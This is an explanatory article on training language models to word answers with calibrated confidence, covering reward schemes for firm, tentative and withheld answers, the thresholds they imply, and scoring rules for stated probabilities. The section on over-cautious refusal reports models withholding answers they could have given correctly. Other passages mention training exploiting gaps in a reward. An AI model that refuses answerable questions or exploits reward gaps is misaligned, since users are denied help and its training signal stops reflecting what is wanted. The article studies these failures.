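# Training language models to sound as sure as they should be: rewards for firm, tentative and withheld answers

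## The proposal to reward tone as well as correctness

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that continues the text it receives one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. They often word a wrong answer as firmly as a right one. Researchers call the invented statements in such answers hallucinations. One proposed remedy is to reward a model during training for its tone as well as its correctness.

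In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a Google model for the capital of Toledo District, which is in Belize. Over repeated attempts, the model sometimes gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes gave Belmopan, the national capital. A chatbot in this position can answer firmly ("The capital is Punta Gorda"), answer tentatively ("I think it's Punta Gorda, but I'm not sure"), or withhold an answer ("I don't know").

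A firm answer is worth the most when it is right, because the reader can use it at once, but it does the most harm when it is wrong, because its wording gives the reader no reason to check it. A tentative answer is worth less when it is right, because the reader still has to check it, though they now know what to look up. When it is wrong, they lose little more than the time spent checking. "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong, so it doesn't mislead the reader, but it doesn't bring them any closer to the answer. These comparisons assume that a hedge such as "I think" carries some information. If a model hedges every sentence, the reader can't tell which ones need checking.

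### How a model learns to answer

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. A pre-trained model is good at continuing text but poor at conversation. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that it may follow a question with an answer or with several more questions, because both occur in ordinary prose. Developers therefore continue the training on questions paired with good answers written by people or other models, and the model learns to produce similar answers. This is called supervised fine-tuning, or behaviour cloning.

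Reinforcement learning does not use example answers. The model writes its own answer, something outside the model gives it a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. When a question has a known answer, a program can set the reward by comparing the model's answer with an answer key. Many questions have no answer key, so for these developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and pick the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the language model using the reward model's scores as rewards.

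Rewarding only correctness gives a model no incentive to express doubt. Suppose the program awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" always earns 0, while a wild guess occasionally earns 1, so the training favours guessing. If the program checks only for the name of the town, "I think it's Punta Gorda" earns the same as "It's Punta Gorda", and the model gains nothing by choosing carefully between them. A confidence reward depends on both whether the answer is right and how sure the model sounds or says it is.

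### Confidence, calibration and faithfulness

In this literature, confidence is the probability that an answer is correct, as stated by the model or estimated from it by researchers. Researchers can estimate it roughly by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. Calibration is agreement between confidence and results, so a well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Faithfulness is agreement between the confidence a model's words convey and its internal uncertainty, even if that uncertainty doesn't predict which answers are correct.

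An answer can be faithful to a model's internal confidence and still be badly calibrated. A model might answer 100 questions, internally give each answer a 90% chance of being right, and open each one with "I'm about 90% sure". The wording is faithful, but if only 60 of the answers are right, a reader who took it at face value would have expected 10 errors and got 40. If the model instead said "about 60%" while its internal estimate stayed at 90%, its answers would be well calibrated but no longer faithful. In training, checking calibration requires knowing which answers were right, while checking faithfulness requires some measure of the model's internal uncertainty but no answer key.

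Work on matching a chatbot's wording to its accuracy predates ChatGPT. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) studied BlenderBot, a chatbot that got fewer than 5% of trivia questions right but worded about 29% of its answers confidently. They trained a separate predictor of whether an answer was correct and used it to set the tone of the reply, without any reward. The share of confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, mostly because the chatbot gave far fewer confident answers.

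### Schulman's diagnosis

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the case for using a reward in an April 2023 talk, "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT". He argued that fine-tuning itself can teach a model to make things up. According to a report of the talk by the news site The Decoder, Schulman pictured the pre-trained network as holding something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it how to read answers off that graph. If the fine-tuning data pair "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi", and the network already holds that fact, it learns to give correct answers. But if the data also pair a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, "Solo", and the network doesn't hold that fact, it can learn to produce a film title even when it has no way to get from the question to the answer.

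Goldberg, whose essay restates Schulman's argument at greater length, divides the second case in two. The model may memorise that one pair, which is harmless but not much use. Or it may generalise from the pair, as the developers hope it will from all their examples, and learn to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The developers cannot leave such examples out, because they do not know what the model knows.

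Leo Gao had reached a similar diagnosis in December 2021, in a post titled *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, and he put it in terms of probability. Let *h* stand for whatever the human demonstrator knew and the model does not. A model that imitates the demonstrator has to spread its predictions over the possible values of *h*:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Drawing an answer *x* from this distribution amounts to picking a value of *h* at random, according to the model's beliefs, and then writing as if that value were known for certain. In the Belize question, suppose the people who wrote the example answers all knew their geography and wrote firm sentences, and the model gives Punta Gorda and Belmopan equal odds. Its best imitation of those people is a firm "Punta Gorda" half the time and a firm "Belmopan" the other half. This is a reasonable forecast of what an expert would write, but the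 model's doubt shows up only in the variation between attempts, so a reader who sees a single answer can't detect it. Gao noted that this failure is silent, and that a model imitating people who know less than it does will, conversely, act less sure than it could.

Later experiments support the diagnosis in part. Gekhman and colleagues sorted thousands of question-and-answer pairs by whether the model could already answer them, counting a fact as unknown if the model missed it in all of 170 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model picked up the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it did so it got worse at other questions. A straight line fitted the pattern well:

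accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 *k* − 8.3 *u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and *u* is the same share for unknown facts. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the questions the model had known best was still 95.6% at the point where further training stopped helping, but fell to 55.8% after fifty passes through the data. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists further controlled studies with the same result for long answers and for instruction data.

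These figures measure lost knowledge, though, which differs from a learned habit of bluffing. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the loss to interference between similar facts. After the model learned that "Bergadena", an invented city-like name, is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about a meaningless label, Loc_fcfb42, did no such harm, even when the model learned many such facts. If the model were learning to answer whether or not it knows, the meaningless labels would probably teach it that just as well. So some of what researchers count as hallucination from fine-tuning is probably a kind of forgetting, which a reward for tone might not fix.

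Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for the habit itself in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters for questions the model could handle, but were split evenly between B and C for questions it could not. On new questions, the less familiar the material was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. It had learned how to respond to unfamiliar questions from the training examples that were beyond its knowledge. If those examples have firm, specific answers, the model will give firm, specific answers when it doesn't know.

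### Teaching when to hedge

Schulman argued that adding examples of doubt to the fine-tuning data can teach a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, but not when to do so, because the people who write the examples cannot see what the model knows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of research on hallucination, that an annotator's "I don't know" records the annotator's ignorance. They add that models trained on such examples cope poorly with kinds of question that the examples did not cover.

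Copying a stronger model's answers has the same problem. Schulman predicted that small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more, since they would learn to give answers that ChatGPT knew but they did not. Goldberg adds that such a model may learn to withhold answers it does know if ChatGPT declined to give them.

Kang and colleagues directly tested the claim about "when", and their result narrows it. They fine-tuned three versions of the model on trivia. The first saw only correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. For the second, the researchers sampled twelve answers to each question from the pre-trained model to identify unfamiliar questions, then relabelled those with "I don't know". This version withheld more answers as questions became less familiar. The third saw just as many "I don't know" labels, but placed at random, and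 it withheld answers at about the same rate whether or not it knew the subject. So examples can teach a model when to withhold an answer if someone first measures what that particular model knows and places the labels accordingly.

In reinforcement learning, the model answers from what it knows and the reward depends on whether the answer is right, so nobody has to guess in advance which questions it can't answer. If the model's internal state differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't, training can link firm wording to one state and doubt to the other. Schulman thought that this condition holds at least for simple questions, where models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer. The rest of the argument depends on this condition, because a model with no usable internal signal could at best learn to hedge on whole subjects.

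Schulman's proposed reward ranks five kinds of reply by their value to a reader. A firm right answer earns the most, followed by a tentative right answer, an uninformative reply such as "I don't know", a tentative wrong answer and finally a firm wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues reproduce the scheme in their survey, in a table that gives a number for each outcome and was already in the 2023 version.

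Kang and colleagues also ran a simpler version of this experiment, with no tentative option. Their two runs differed only in the reward. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward penalized withholding an answer as much as getting it wrong, but withheld its answers when withholding carried no penalty.

Examples are still useful under this scheme. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already produces sometimes, and Goldberg points out that a model may never say "I don't know" on its own, which would leave nothing to reward. He suggests first fine-tuning the model on some examples of withheld answers, then using the reward to teach it when to withhold them. He also worries that the model will withhold answers too often, and regards that as an open research question.

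One commenter on Goldberg's essay disputed the argument by pointing to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose paper Schulman had co-authored. The versions that were only fine-tuned hallucinated less than those that also went through RLHF, which looks like the opposite of what the theory predicts. Another commenter replied that this held only for the largest version of the model. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still describes the effect of RLHF on hallucination as debated. The InstructGPT result is evidence against the idea that RLHF automatically reduces hallucination, but it is much weaker evidence against Schulman's proposal, because InstructGPT's reward came from people's preferences between answers and had no separate penalty for being firmly wrong.

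### Why the reward is the hard part

Schulman named several obstacles, which concern the reward more than the language model. OpenAI's reward model at the time learned from rankings. It could predict which of two answers people would prefer, but it couldn't usefully indicate how much better that answer was.

The usual training formula shows why. If *r* is the reward model's score, training makes the following quantity small for each pair of answers that people have compared, where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

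−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Suppose nine in ten raters prefer a tentative wrong answer to a firm wrong one. The formula's average value is then lowest when the two scores differ by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If nine in ten also prefer a tidy list to a clumsy paragraph, the best gap there is also about 2.2. The gap depends on how many raters agree, not on how much harm the worse answer would do.

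The effect of a reward for tone depends on the sizes of the gaps between the scores for the five outcomes, because two schemes can rank the outcomes in the same order and still favor different behavior. If a scheme penalizes a firm error only slightly more than a tentative one, a model does best by being firm nearly all the time, but if the difference is large, it does best by hedging unless it is almost certain.

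Long answers raise a different problem, because the five outcomes suit a question with a one-line answer. ChatGPT typically writes several paragraphs, which are seldom entirely wrong. They mix true statements with false ones or, in Schulman's extreme case, contain a single error in a hundred lines of code. Some statements are misleading without being false. A single score for the whole reply cannot show which sentence should have been hedged.

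Raters may lack the information to check a claim, in which case they choose by impression. Schulman described RLHF as rewarding "what's convincing, what sounds right". This is a problem for a reward meant to teach caution, because a firm answer tends to sound more convincing than a hedged one, and later studies have found reward models that favour confident wording. Using a reward model to check claims doesn't solve the problem, because reward models have gaps in their knowledge too. Kang and colleagues trained some to judge whether answers were true. On unfamiliar material, the models' judgements drifted towards the usual verdict for unfamiliar examples in training, so one model judged nearly all unfamiliar answers true and another judged them false.

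Gao had broadly foreseen this. He argued that reinforcement learning in principle favours calibration, because a model that is consistently too sure or not sure enough earns less reward. But that holds only if the reward captures what its designers care about, and a model under strong training pressure tends to exploit whatever the reward leaves out. He suggested a penalty that would be small for changes in how sure the model sounds and large for any other change. He doubted that the standard penalty for drifting away from the original model could achieve this, since it treats every kind of change alike.

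Under Schulman's proposal, developers therefore don't have to find out in advance everything a model knows, which would be impossible. Instead, they need a reward that reflects both whether each answer was true and how sure its wording sounded, and that gives the right score to each combination. Where an answer key exists, it can settle whether the answer was true. The proposal depends on whether anyone can build a reward that gets the rest right, and keeps getting it right while a model is trained to maximize it.

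## Choosing the rewards for firm, tentative and withheld answers

Schulman's scheme ranks five kinds of reply, but a training program needs a numerical reward for each. These rewards determine how sure a model must be before answering has a higher expected reward than withholding an answer, and how much surer it must be before a firm answer has a higher expected reward than a hedged one. Calculating these two thresholds from the rewards takes only a little algebra, and doing so reveals a flaw in the published values.

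### From payoffs to thresholds

Suppose the model's best answer to a question has probability *p* of being right, and "I don't know" earns 0. Let a firm answer earn *a* if it is right and lose *b* if it is wrong, and let a tentative answer earn *c* or lose *d*. The average reward for each tone is then:

firm: *ap* − *b*(1 − *p*)

tentative: *cp* − *d*(1 − *p*)

withheld: 0

Each of these is a straight line when plotted against *p*. The firm line is the steepest. It starts lowest, at −*b* for an answer that is certainly wrong, and ends highest, at *a* for an answer that is certainly right. The withheld line is flat. After training, a model that could judge *p* accurately should use whichever tone has the highest line at that value of *p*, so its thresholds for changing tone would be where those lines cross. Adding the same amount to all five rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive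 number, does not move the crossing points.

Zhang and colleagues give these values as an example of Schulman's scheme: +1 for a firm right answer, +0.5 for a tentative right answer, 0 for an uninformative reply, −2 for a tentative wrong answer and −4 for a firm wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is 5*p* − 4 when firm and 2.5*p* − 2 when tentative. The tentative rewards are exactly half the firm ones, so both expected rewards are zero at *p* = 0.8. Above 0.8, a firm answer earns twice as much on average as a tentative one. Below 0.8, both expected rewards are negative, so "I don't know" is better. A model that maximized this reward would answer firmly when it was more than 80% sure and withhold its answer when it was less sure, so it would never have a reason to answer tentatively.

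The values do favour a tentative answer over a firm one when *p* is below 0.8. At *p* = 0.6, for example, a tentative answer loses 0.5 on average and a firm one loses 1. A model that never says "I don't know" could therefore learn to hedge from these values, but it would stop hedging once it learned to withhold answers.

Lowering the penalty for a tentative wrong answer from 2 to 0.5 repairs the scheme. The expected reward for a tentative answer becomes *p* − 0.5, which is zero at *p* = 0.5 and equals the expected reward for a firm answer at *p* = 0.875. The model now does best to withhold when *p* is below 0.5, answer tentatively from 0.5 to 0.875, and answer firmly above that.

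| Chance of being right | Firm | Tentative (error costs 2) | Tentative (error costs 0.5) | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 |

In general, a tentative answer breaks even at *p* = *d*/(*c* + *d*) and a firm one at *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). A middle band exists only if the tentative answer breaks even first, which simplifies to:

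*d*/*b* < *c*/*a*

Hedging has to reduce the loss from a wrong answer by a larger proportion than it reduces the gain from a right one. Schulman's values halve both, while the repaired version halves the gain and cuts the loss to an eighth.

A designer can also start from the thresholds and work back to the payoffs. To make a model withhold below *L* and answer firmly above *U*, fix the two gains *a* and *c*, then set:

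*d* = *cL*/(1 − *L*)

*b* = *d* + (*a* − *c*)*U*/(1 − *U*)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 if it is firm and 0.5 if it is tentative, and the model should switch from withholding to tentative answers at a confidence of 0.3 and from tentative to firm answers at 0.9. The penalty should then be about 0.21 for a tentative error and about 4.71 for a firm one. The penalty for a tentative error can be small, but it can't be zero, because a tentative guess would then never score lower than "I don't know" and the rewards would never favor withholding an answer.

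A model may not learn to use the middle band, the range of confidence in which a tentative answer earns the most on average. In the repaired scheme, a tentative answer's average reward is at most 0.3 higher than that of the next-best tone, while the reward for a single firm answer differs by 5 depending on whether it is right. Training has to average over many attempts to detect such a small advantage. The program that assigns the reward also has to recognize hedges.

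### The case for penalizing errors

Without the tentative tone, only one threshold remains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote the payoffs directly in terms of that threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). The average reward for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which is correct for a threshold of two thirds. The same formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for Schulman's firm answers, which have a penalty of 4.

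*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised paper published in *Nature*, gives an equivalent version without penalties. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and "I don't know" scores *t*. If *t* is 0.75, guessing has a higher expected score than withholding only when the model's confidence is above 75%.

Scoring by accuracy alone is the case *t* = 0, in which even a wild guess scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why hallucinations persist although many methods reduce them. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their scores on standard tests. Of ten influential tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but this could still be lower than the credit for a fair answer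 containing errors.

They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and withheld the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 for each error, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When the researchers told both models to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%, so its earlier lower accuracy was due to withheld answers rather than less knowledge.

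Judging by accuracy alone can also lead developers to reject a method that reduces errors. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro each question twice and withheld the answer if the two replies disagreed. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but the score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.43 to 0.52. These results establish that accuracy scores favour guessing, but they don't measure how much of the guessing in released models comes from developers pursuing such scores.

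### Training with a three-valued reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the incentive more directly by training a model with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. For comparison, they trained another copy with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know". Under the two-valued reward, every reply gets −1, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the three-valued reward, "I don't know" scores above the average. More generally, it does so exactly when the wrong answers in the group outnumber the right ones, so the group gives a rough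 estimate of *p*.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small open models from Meta and Alibaba, on questions from a benchmark called CRAG. They tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents to consult. Another language model marked the answers. These are the percentages for Llama on CRAG with documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
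|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The two-valued reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated "I don't know", as expected from the incentive argument. The three-valued reward halved the errors but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Averaged over the four benchmarks, accuracy fell further, from 52.2% to 44.4%, while errors fell from 47.7% to 18.8%. On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the model withheld 84.5% of its answers and got the rest wrong.

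Wei and colleagues rank methods by the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. This is the same rule as the three-valued reward, so the winning model was trained on the rule used to score it, and most of its rivals were not. Its lead doesn't depend entirely on that choice, because it also came first when the researchers added or subtracted half a point for each withheld answer. They did not try a larger penalty for errors. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 0.75, and the model is not cautious enough for that because it was trained for a threshold of 0.5. The 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong in the table would give it a score of −1.6, slightly worse than withholding every answer.

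They also varied the reward for "I don't know", which lets us check the algebra. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. As the reward rose, the model withheld more of its answers (15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%) and its errors fell (26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8%), as predicted.

The sizes of the changes fit less well. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 should make the model withhold answers that have between a 50% and a 75% chance of being right. Withheld answers rose by 9.7 points and right answers fell by 6.1 points, so about 63% of the newly withheld answers would have been right, which is within that range. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 should give a figure between 25% and 50%, but withheld answers rose by 8.6 points and right answers fell by only 1.1 points, which gives about 13%. The model with the lowest threshold was evidently still giving many answers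 that it should have withheld. These are net differences between separately trained models, so this check is only rough.

### Over-cautious refusal

A model can also be over-cautious, which means it withholds answers whose chance of being right is above the threshold. Withholding some right answers does not by itself show over-caution, because a model that correctly withholds answers with a 40% chance of being right will, on average, withhold four right answers in every ten.

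The clearest example of over-caution in the TruthRL experiments comes from fine-tuning. The researchers took the training questions that the original model had answered wrongly in all 256 attempts, changed their answers to "I don't know", and fine-tuned the model on the result, a method called R-Tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model got 83.0% right. After R-Tuning, it withheld 91.3% of its answers and got 2.4% right. Close to nine in ten of the newly withheld answers would have been right, too many to justify withholding them under any ordinary threshold. The model trained with the three-valued reward withheld 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

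Qwen also withheld some answers that would have been right, but this was easier to justify. Without documents to consult, it averaged 28.6% right and 70.6% wrong after training with the two-valued reward, compared with 18.6% right and 12.9% wrong with the three-valued one. Right answers therefore fell by 10 points, while wrong ones fell by 57.7. Only about 15% of the answers it withheld would have been right, far below the 50% threshold.

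Part of the difference may come from when the model's knowledge is measured. R-Tuning's labels record what the model knew before training and stay fixed while the model changes. Wei and colleagues added the same measurements from before training to the three-valued reward, giving +1 for "I don't know" on questions the model had always missed. The average score fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2, and they attribute the drop to the fixed labels.

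Reinforcement learning can also make a model over-cautious. If a model starts to answer a certain kind of question with "I don't know" every time, all the replies in a group earn the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal. The model then can't learn to answer those questions, even if it could have answered them. Goldberg worries about the opposite case, in which a model never says "I don't know".

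In their survey, Zhang and colleagues warned of over-caution and blamed either a badly designed reward or poor training data for the reward model. In their example, a July 2023 version of ChatGPT was asked to introduce the film *The Only Thing* and wrote a long paragraph about a "captivating drama". Asked for the film's genre, it replied that it knew of no such film. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it had withheld information it had. But the paragraph gives no director, cast or year, and ChatGPT may have invented it, in which case the refusal was the better reply. Judging whether a refusal is over-cautious requires some evidence that the model would have answered correctly.

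### Telling the model the threshold

A fixed set of rewards trains a model for one confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the threshold in the question instead, with an instruction that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the penalty for a wrong answer. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it adjusts to the stated threshold, answering when its chance of being right is above *t* and withholding otherwise.

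Instructions alone had a limited effect on four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). All four withheld more answers as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so they would have done better to withhold every answer.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train the skill in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. For each problem they drew a threshold at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the question, and applied the matching penalty for wrong answers. This failed in preliminary tests on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model withheld about the same share of answers whatever the stated threshold. It withheld too many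 even at *t* = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and often got fewer right than a model trained only for correctness. The researchers suspect that varying the threshold made the training signal too noisy. They tested only one small model for sixty training steps, so the result is weak evidence that the approach can't work.

They had more success when they separated the model's confidence from the decision to answer, and they did this in two ways.

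- **Stated confidence.** The model always gives an answer, together with a number for its chance of being right. A simple rule outside the model then withholds the answer if the number is below *t*. For training, the researchers averaged the reward over all possible thresholds. The result is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right.
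- **Critic value.** PPO, a common training algorithm, uses a second network called a critic to predict how much reward each reply will earn. When the reward is for correctness alone, that prediction can serve as a confidence estimate, and the model doesn't have to state one.

The researchers tested both on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The last column shows the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, as a multiple of the ratio when the model always answers. Wu and colleagues report the logarithm of this figure.

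| Model | Right when always answering | AUROC | Right-to-wrong ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained for correctness only | 36.1% | 0.786 | × 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | × 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic value | 38.7% | 0.881 | × 3.3 |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 68.0% | 0.706 | × 1.2 |

Neither method reduced accuracy, and both separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, although GPT-5 solved far more of the problems. The comparison favours the small model because it had trained on mathematics with a reward for this purpose, while the researchers only asked GPT-5 for its confidence.

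SimpleQA was a harder test for the small model, which had trained only on mathematics and got 5.8% of the questions right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.704, up from 0.561 for the original model, so some of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones carried over to a new subject. GPT-5 reached 0.838. The small model was still badly overconfident, with a gap of about 46 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, so an outside rule with a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted many wrong answers. The critic's estimates carried over less well on most measures, and their gap was about 67 points.

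Wu and colleagues also addressed Schulman's problem with long answers, where a single score doesn't identify which statement deserved a hedge. They had the model attach a confidence to every step of a solution. The answer key covered only the final result, so they had to combine these confidences into one number for training. Multiplying them lets the model stay overconfident about each step. Ten steps at 80%, for example, multiply to about 11%, which is a suitable confidence for a solution that is probably wrong. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to find its weakest step. When GPT-5 judged the individual steps, AUROC rose from 0.617 for the original model to 0.741 with multiplication and 0.788 with the lowest confidence. So a reward based only on the final result can teach a model something about where its errors are in a solution, at least in mathematics, where a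 bad step usually spoils the result.

### Who should choose the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented weight limit for a lift. The direction of an error can matter too, since overstating the limit is worse than understating it. They point out that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but give no numbers.

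"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that, for tests, stating the confidence threshold matters more than choosing the ideal one. A single model can in principle do best at every stated threshold, even if the test writer chose the numbers arbitrarily. When the threshold is hidden, developers have to guess how much caution the test rewards, and only a perfect model could do best at every setting.

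People using a chatbot rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so someone has to choose a default. A model's developer is poorly placed to choose one default for every use, because the same model may help with a pub quiz and with a drug dose. A company that builds a medical service on the model knows more about how much harm an error would do there. If the model states its confidence, the developer can train it once and each service can set its own threshold, or two if it wants a tentative band. A service that withholds answers marked below 0.9 gets the protection it expects only if answers marked 0.9 are right about nine times in ten.

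## Scoring a stated probability

Rewards for firm, tentative and withheld answers sort a model's answers into three bands. If an answer with a 55% chance of being right and one with an 85% chance fall in the same band, the rewards don't train the model to distinguish them. A finer method is to have the model give a probability with its answer, such as "Punta Gorda, 0.6", and to reward both. This works only if the reward formula pays the most, on average, for stating the true probability, and not every formula does.

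### Proper scoring rules

Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.4 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, or 0.48 on average. Stating 1 gives no penalty when the answer is right and a penalty of 1 when it is wrong, or 0.4 on average. Since stating 1 has the lower average penalty, a model trained this way would learn to exaggerate its certainty.

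Squaring the distance solves the problem. The squared distance is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. If the true probability is *p* and the model states *q*, the average penalty is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Both sides multiply out to *p* − 2*pq* + *q*², so they are equal. The last term, *p*(1 − *p*), doesn't depend on *q*. The term before it, (*q* − *p*)², is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

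The logarithmic rule is another. Its penalty is −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The average penalty has a slope of (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/*q*, which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the minimum is again at *q* = *p*. These are the penalties under both rules for one answer stated at three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Brier, right | Brier, wrong | Logarithmic, right | Logarithmic, wrong |
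|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |

The two rules differ most near certainty. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at a confidence of 0.99 and grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. Stating 0.59 when the true probability is 0.5 raises the average penalty by about 0.008 under the Brier rule and 0.016 under the logarithmic rule. Stating 0.99 when the true probability is 0.9 raises the Brier penalty by about the same amount, but the logarithmic penalty by 0.14. The logarithmic rule therefore penalizes a model much more for failing to distinguish "very likely" from "certain".

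### RLCR: one reward for the answer and the number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with the usual reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The prompt tells the model to write four labelled parts: its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence between 0 and 1. One version of the prompt asks for specific doubts in the analysis, such as an ambiguity in the question, and tells the model not to suggest fixes. A program then compares the answer with the answer key and calculates the reward, which is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score:

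right: 1 − (1 − *q*)²

wrong: −*q*²

An answer stated with a probability of 0.9 earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. At 0.6 the rewards are 0.84 and −0.36, and at 0.2 they are 0.36 and −0.04. A separate reward encourages the model to keep to the four-part format.

Subtracting a penalty for poor confidence could in principle tempt a model to give worse answers whose chances are easier to state. Damani and colleagues proved that this reward has no such effect at its optimum. The average reward is *p* minus the average Brier score, which simplifies to:

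*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

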